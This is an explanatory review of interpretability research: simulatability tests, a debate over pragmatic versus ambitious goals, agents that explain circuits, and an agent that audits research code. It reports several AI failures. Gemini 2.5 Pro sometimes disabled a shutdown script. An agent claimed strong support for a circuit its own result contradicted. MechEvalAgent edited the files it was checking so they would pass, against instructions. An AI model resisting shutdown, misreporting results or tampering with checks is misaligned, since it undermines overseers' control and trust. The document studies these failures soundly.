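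Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, researchers increasingly use language models in their place. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that these simulators can make predictions without using the explanation. A simulator that resembles the model under study might predict its answers well from the input alone, which would make a useless explanation look successful.

The nested-list circuit would be a good subject for the missing experiment. One group could see the full explanation, including the averaging step. A second could see only the list of important components, and a third could spend the same amount of time trying out prompts. All three would then predict how the model closes lists of various lengths. If the first group did better than the second, knowing what the parts do would have helped. If the first group did no better than the third, the explanation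 might still be true, but prompting would have been at least as useful for making these predictions.

### Progress on tasks or full understanding

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give such comparisons. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the Google DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and would measure its progress on "proxy tasks", which have a measurable result and stand in for a larger goal, such as detecting a model that deceives its developers.

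The best argument for this approach is the experience of Nanda and colleagues, who spent much of 2024 looking for sparse autoencoder designs that reconstructed activations more accurately with fewer active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a slightly smaller error meant for understanding a model. They say they learned far more when they tried to use the features for something.

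They also recommend trying the simplest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions were the cause. They told it explicitly that shutdown took priority, and it complied every time. Reaching this conclusion took less work than finding a circuit would have.

Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defends the aim of full mechanistic understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. His strongest argument is that a model that behaves well in every test might be either trustworthy or scheming, and what we should expect it to do later depends on which is true. Gao compares testing from the outside to debugging a program with print statements, which reveal a little at a time and can mislead. He also argues that people who know why a safety method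 works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working, especially if future systems differ greatly from current ones.

Gao rejects the complaint that this kind of research has no measure of progress, pointing to demanding tests such as causal scrubbing. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they use weaker tests and try to work up to the stricter ones. Progress can therefore be measured, but the zero scores show how far away full understanding is.

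A commenter on the essay doubts that the goal is attainable, because being certain of any answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that could make the answer wrong. The commenter also says that self-repair and negative heads make even a less certain answer hard to defend. GPT-2's name circuit has both, and its behaviour is much simpler than scheming. But Gao's argument doesn't depend on complete understanding. A partial account would be enough if it distinguished a trustworthy model from a scheming one, though researchers would need some way to check that account.

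Critics of the pragmatic approach worry about what happens to research that doesn't improve a task score. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, imagines two scoreboards, one for understanding and one for changing a chosen metric. Work on a model's internals takes more effort than the simpler methods it has to compete with. Over time, the projects that do best on the metric survive, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The automated version of SHIFT gives this worry some support, since reading the features became optional once the procedure was turned into a score.

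The post's example is the natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that it can describe structure that isn't in the activation, and that they can't tell which part of the activation produced a given description. It may still be useful, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes reusing the auditing game to test it, which at least checks whether the descriptions lead investigators to the right objective.

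Nanda and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They warn that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", and they advise researchers to keep looking for ways a task might diverge from the real goal. They also count a falsifiable prediction derived from a hypothesis as a proxy task. By that standard, testing whether long lists mislead the model is a task about understanding, and the two scoreboards are less separate than the blog post suggests. The auditing game is another such task, although investigators can sometimes find the right answer from suspicious documents in its data without learning anything about the mechanism.

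Much of the disagreement comes from using one test for two different claims. Researchers who claim that a tool is useful should compare it with the best simple alternative, and sparse autoencoders have often done poorly in that comparison so far. To support a claim that an explanation is true, they need a prediction on which rival explanations disagree. The finding that GPT-2 tracks which side of "and" a name is on would be just as true if ordinary patching had revealed it, but it would then be weaker evidence that the autoencoder is useful.

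## AI agents that explain circuits

Discovery methods leave people to work out what the parts of a circuit do. Researchers have begun to give this job to agents, which are language models that can call software tools, read the results and decide what to try next. In 2026, two teams gave agents circuits that a search or a researcher had already located, then compared the agents' explanations with reference explanations.

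### One component at a time

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, by Tal Haklay and colleagues, describes an agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.1. For each component, the agent starts with 20 task prompts and some initial measurements. It can then check where a head attends, convert a component's output into logits, patch in the output from another prompt, and write new prompts. In each round it interprets the latest results, lists several hypotheses and chooses experiments to test them. On average, it took 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls to settle on a description. Claude then groups components with similar descriptions.

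The agent tested head 9.9, a name mover in GPT-2 small, by trying other verbs, changing the order of the names, adding a third person and replacing people with companies. It concluded that the head attends to the person who isn't acting and promotes that person's name, but only in sentences about people. This resembles the published account, except that the agent overlooked the S-inhibition heads and attributed the selection of the name to head 9.9. An agent that studies each component separately can easily make this mistake, because the head's attention looks the same whether the name is selected in that head or elsewhere in the model.

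Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's descriptions with published ones for six tasks: the name task in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160M, Greater-Than, acronyms, and two tasks about the colours and locations of objects. To score the descriptions, GPT-5 matched each one to a published role in that task's circuit. The agent scored fairly well, but so did a much simpler baseline in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its description in one pass. The agent gained no consistent advantage from choosing its own experiments.

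The scoring may be too coarse to reveal a difference between the agent and the one-pass baseline. The judge chooses among two to seven published roles, so a vague description can still match the right one. Greater-Than has only two roles, one for all eight attention heads and the other for all four MLP blocks, so a description that revealed only the type of component could get full marks. The score also doesn't depend on how the agent reached its answer, so the agent gets no credit for testing a hypothesis on new sentences, which the baseline cannot do.

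### Reciting the circuit from memory

A model may also have memorised the published answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the name circuit without giving it experimental results, it listed every head in five of the seven classes, with their roles. Its only errors in those classes were two extra duplicate-token heads. The agent's ordinary output gave little sign of this memorisation. The agent did not mention recognising the task, its descriptions were imperfect, and most of them avoided the original paper's terms.

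Besides recalling a published circuit from memory, an agent can take a shortcut by guessing how the circuit works. On the task of tracking which object is in which box, Claude said it did not know the circuit but still guessed a procedure similar to the published one. Researchers have explained only a few behaviours in detail, and a model trained on a lot of text can often guess how the circuits for them would work.

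To find out whether the agent used its experiments at all, the researchers mixed the real results on the name task with randomly rearranged ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to "Mary", 0.1 to "John" and 0.1 to "store", and the scrambling swaps the values for "Mary" and "store". At α = 0.7, the agent receives values of 0.31 for "Mary" and 0.59 for "store". At α = 1, it receives only scrambled results.

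The accuracy of both the agent and the one-pass baseline hardly changed up to a noise level of about α = 0.7, then fell substantially. A system that recited the published circuit would have stayed accurate throughout, so memory alone can't explain the scores. At lower noise, memory may have compensated for the scrambling, or the real pattern may still have been visible across several prompts, since random scrambling tends to put the false peak on different words in different prompts.

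Even the drop at high noise does not rule out help from memory. The agent was instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it may have followed bad data instead of what it remembered. A better test would show the agent the real results for head 9.9 but label them as coming from a head with a different published role, so that memory and evidence would support different descriptions.

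### A disputed previous-token head

Some disagreements with the published accounts may not be the agent's mistakes. Tigges and colleagues (2024) labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head in their circuit for the name task, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show the expected attention pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 samples from the Pile, a large collection of text, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

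The previous token gets the most attention only 42% of the time, so the label does not describe what the head does everywhere. But the label still has a basis. If the top token were picked at random from 50 earlier tokens, it would be the previous one about 2% of the time, so 42% is a strong tendency. Counting only the top token is also crude, because a head that gives 40% of its attention to the previous token and 45% to another counts as a failure, just like a head that ignores the previous token.

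The test on ordinary text also doesn't settle what the head does in the name circuit. To find out, someone would have to patch the path from head 2.6 to the induction heads on sentences about Mary and John, and check whether it carries the identity of the previous token. There is no new explanation of what the head does in the other 58% of cases. The agent helped by raising a doubt that led people to make a simple count, but the result only narrows the old explanation.

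The researchers found a similar problem in a Llama model with seven billion parameters. In the task about objects in boxes, the published account describes 40 heads as "value fetchers" that attend to the right object and copy it to the end of the prompt. But 28 of the 40 heads gave the right object the most attention in less than half of 500 examples. Head 24.5 did so in 17% of examples, and in 66% the token its output promoted most was a wrong object. The heads may still retrieve the right object as a group, but the label describes many of them poorly.

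### Swapping heads to test a grouping

If published explanations can be incomplete and models can memorize them, a test that does not rely on them would be useful. Haklay and colleagues propose one that swaps the weights of two attention heads. If the heads perform the same function, the swap should hardly change the model's predictions.

They make two separate swaps, one for where a head attends (the query and key matrices) and one for what it writes (the value and output matrices). After each swap, they measure how far the model's predictions have moved, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. The distance between two heads is

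½ × (change after the query–key swap + change after the value–output swap)

averaged over 40 prompts. They then use the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well a set of groups fits the distances. For a head whose average distance is a to the rest of its own group and b to the nearest other group, the score is

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the score is 0.5. The best possible score is 1, and a negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows averages over all the heads in each circuit:

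| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-pass baseline, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Name task, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups score higher than random ones on every task, so the test detects some real structure. Groupings with higher scores also tended to match the published ones more closely, except on the name task in Pythia. But even the published groups score close to zero on the coloured objects task. Either those groups combine heads with different functions, or swapping weights is an unreliable way to compare heads.

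Swapping two heads may not reliably show whether they have the same function. Two heads in different layers could do the same job but read from and write to different directions of the residual stream, so exchanging their weights would break both. And two heads that hardly affect the model's output on the chosen prompts would seem interchangeable even if their functions differ.

A more basic limitation is that the test never uses the descriptions. An agent that correctly groups the three name movers but says they detect punctuation would get the same score as one that describes them correctly. A high score is evidence that the heads in each group behave alike, so it can help a researcher choose between several runs of an agent. The description of the heads' shared function needs a separate test.

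### Circuits with no published answer

Khan and colleagues reduced the problem of memory by using circuits that earlier papers had not explained part by part. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 of the small transformers in InterpBench and leaves out the name task. They traced each of the 163 components in these circuits to its step in the specified program and recorded its role.

The agent receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it must choose one of five role labels and describe the role in words:

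- Indicator: detects whether a token has some property.
- Mapper: transforms the value at a single position.
- Combiner: merges two or more signals.
- Aggregator: summarises information from several positions, for example as a count.
- Router: moves content from one position to another.

The agent must also state what task the whole circuit performs. Two language models grade each description, and Khan and colleagues keep the lower grade. Those grades agreed well with human ratings on a sample.

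Their agent is called HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain) and works through the components one by one:

1. Observe the component's activations or attention, by writing and running code.
2. Propose a hypothesis about what it does.
3. Plan an intervention that could refute the hypothesis, and run it.
4. If the hypothesis fails, return to step 2 with this result. Stop after three hypotheses.

HyVE receives the five labels only after this loop, so that they don't limit its hypotheses. It then chooses the labels and describes the task.

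In one example, HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, examined the fraction program, which tracks the share of "x" tokens. It found that the first MLP block's output was very different for "x" than for other tokens, and hypothesized that the block detects "x". It then replaced the block's output for another token with its output for "x", and did the reverse. In both cases, the model behaved almost exactly as if the token's identity had changed, which directly supports the hypothesis.

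HyVE's explanation of the next component, an attention head, was less accurate. It described the head as attending mainly to the positions with "x", but the head spreads its attention evenly and averages the detector's output. To test its explanation, HyVE proposed replacing the head's output with its average and checking whether the fractions became wrong. They should become wrong under either description, so the test could show that the head matters but not which description is right.

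### Correct answers without a test

The results depended heavily on the language model behind the agent:

| Model | Correct labels | Description quality (0–1) | Correct task descriptions | Code runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

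The label scores are less impressive than they look. Mappers make up 72 of the 120 MLP blocks, and aggregators make up 32 of the 43 attention heads. Someone who labelled every MLP block a mapper and every head an aggregator would therefore be right 64% of the time without examining any activations. Description quality is a better measure of what the agents worked out, and the best score for it is 0.59.

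Human raters found that GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, although they often disagreed on this measure. But nearly half of its code failed, so many of those tests produced no usable result. Claude's code was much more reliable, but its plans were weaker. Common coding errors included giving tensors the wrong shape and miscounting token positions. Khan and colleagues suggest that better software could prevent many of these failures without changing how the agent reasons.

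Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE without the validation step, so that it kept its first hypothesis. Description quality barely changed for GPT-5.4 and Qwen, falling by 0.01, but it fell by 0.06 for Gemini and 0.07 for Claude. They rightly say that this does not justify skipping validation, because an untested hypothesis is a guess even when it is correct. On a new circuit, there would be no known answer to show which guesses were correct.

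Guessing is easier here than it would be in most language models, because the average circuit has only two components and a few inputs and outputs may be enough to suggest what each must do. The task descriptions are especially weak evidence that an agent understood the circuit, since HyVE's instructions tell the agent to trust the examples over the mechanism it found if the two conflict.

Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, worked on 31 of the tasks with the same underlying model and information as HyVE but without the prescribed steps. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE, about 77% of the time, although its labels and component descriptions were worse. It intervened on the model being studied in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it inferred the answer from the examples without loading the model. A reader who saw only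 the final descriptions might not know which ones had causal evidence behind them.

### Adding three numbers

Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on a circuit that an ordinary language model, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, uses to complete "A+B+C=". Mamidanna and colleagues (2025) had found that the model brings information about the three numbers to the last token and does the calculation there. The models behind HyVE are less likely to have memorized this finding, because it was published after their reported training cutoffs.

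The circuit contained ten components, and Khan and colleagues worked out the reference roles themselves with interventions on 99 sums that Llama gets right. Five attention heads carry the numbers to the last token. Setting their output there to zero had these effects:

| Heads removed | Number they carry | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16.21 | A | 19.2% |
| 15.13 | B | 37.4% |
| 15.3 | C | 74.7% |
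| 15.3 and 15.31 | C | 41.4% |
| 15.3, 15.31 and 16.1 | C | 12.1% |

Head 15.31 is a backup for 15.3, and 16.1 is a backup for both. Removing 15.31 alone leaves accuracy at 98.0%, so an experimenter who tested one head at a time would think it hardly matters.

The researchers deliberately kept four other components that seem important but aren't needed. When they converted the output of the last MLP block into logits, the correct answer was among the top five tokens in 57% of cases, yet removing the block lowered accuracy only to 99.0%. Another late MLP block and two late heads also seemed to promote the answer, but removing any of these left accuracy unchanged. Calling these components "redundant" means only that they are unnecessary while the rest of the model is intact, not that they have no function.

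Three people rated HyVE's descriptions of the ten components:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark by a small margin, but it did much worse here because it often treated a component's apparent support for the answer as proof that the model being studied depended on that component. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models that wrote the descriptions. Still, the reversal suggests that success on small built circuits may not carry over to a circuit with backup components and misleading signals.

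Claude first hypothesized that head 16.1 was a main carrier of C, because the head attends mostly to that number. Removing the head had no effect, which refuted the idea. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup and removed it together with 15.3 and 15.31, and accuracy fell sharply. The first hypothesis was a reasonable reading of the attention pattern, so an agent without the validation step would probably have kept it. This case is better evidence for the value of testing than the benchmark scores, because the test changed the explanation.

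### Checking a report against its code

An agent can also run a good experiment and then misreport it. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an agent that checks interpretability research by running the code behind it. They applied it to 30 projects, 10 written by people and 20 produced by an AI agent. Half of the AI projects repeated published studies, and the other half investigated open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

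MechEvalAgent answers yes-or-no questions about each project. It checks whether the conclusions match the recorded results and whether the code runs. A fresh session then tries to reproduce the results from the plan and code without seeing the original report, so it can't copy the conclusions. The agent also tests whether the findings hold for new inputs or another model.

An AI agent that repeated the name-task study reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the published circuit. But the circuit it had tested retained −4.2% of the model's performance, so on average the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on a conclusion it remembered from training. The agent kept the familiar conclusion despite its own result, unlike in the scrambling experiment, where bad data led to worse descriptions.

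In another project, on questions that a text doesn't answer, removing the supposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. A third project, on acronyms, reported a correlation of 0.66. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 and found that the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the project had not disclosed. The human projects also had problems: one repository lacked the code for two analyses described in its paper, and another contained a notebook that would not open.

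Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check, which tests whether the plan, code, results and conclusions fit together. The checks include ones for repeated code and missing error bars, and Bai and colleagues counted a check as failed if MechEvalAgent marked it as failed in any of three runs, so these figures do not mean that most of the findings were false.

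Human experts used the same checklists and agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80% of the items. It found 67 of the 87 problems they found, plus 51 they had not reported. When it could read only the final report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average, which is no better than chance for yes-or-no questions. Without running the code, it marked too many items as failed, so reading a report sceptically could not replace running the experiment.

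The evidence for MechEvalAgent has gaps. Only one expert reviewed each project, and all three experts were among the paper's authors. They rated the agent's assessments highly, but no outside reviewer confirmed the 51 additional problems. Some disagreements were only about whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant. People also found 20 problems that the agent missed. In one case, the report presented a neuron's score as an average over several tasks, but the score came from translation alone.

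In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking to make them pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect changes, so people still had to monitor the agent.
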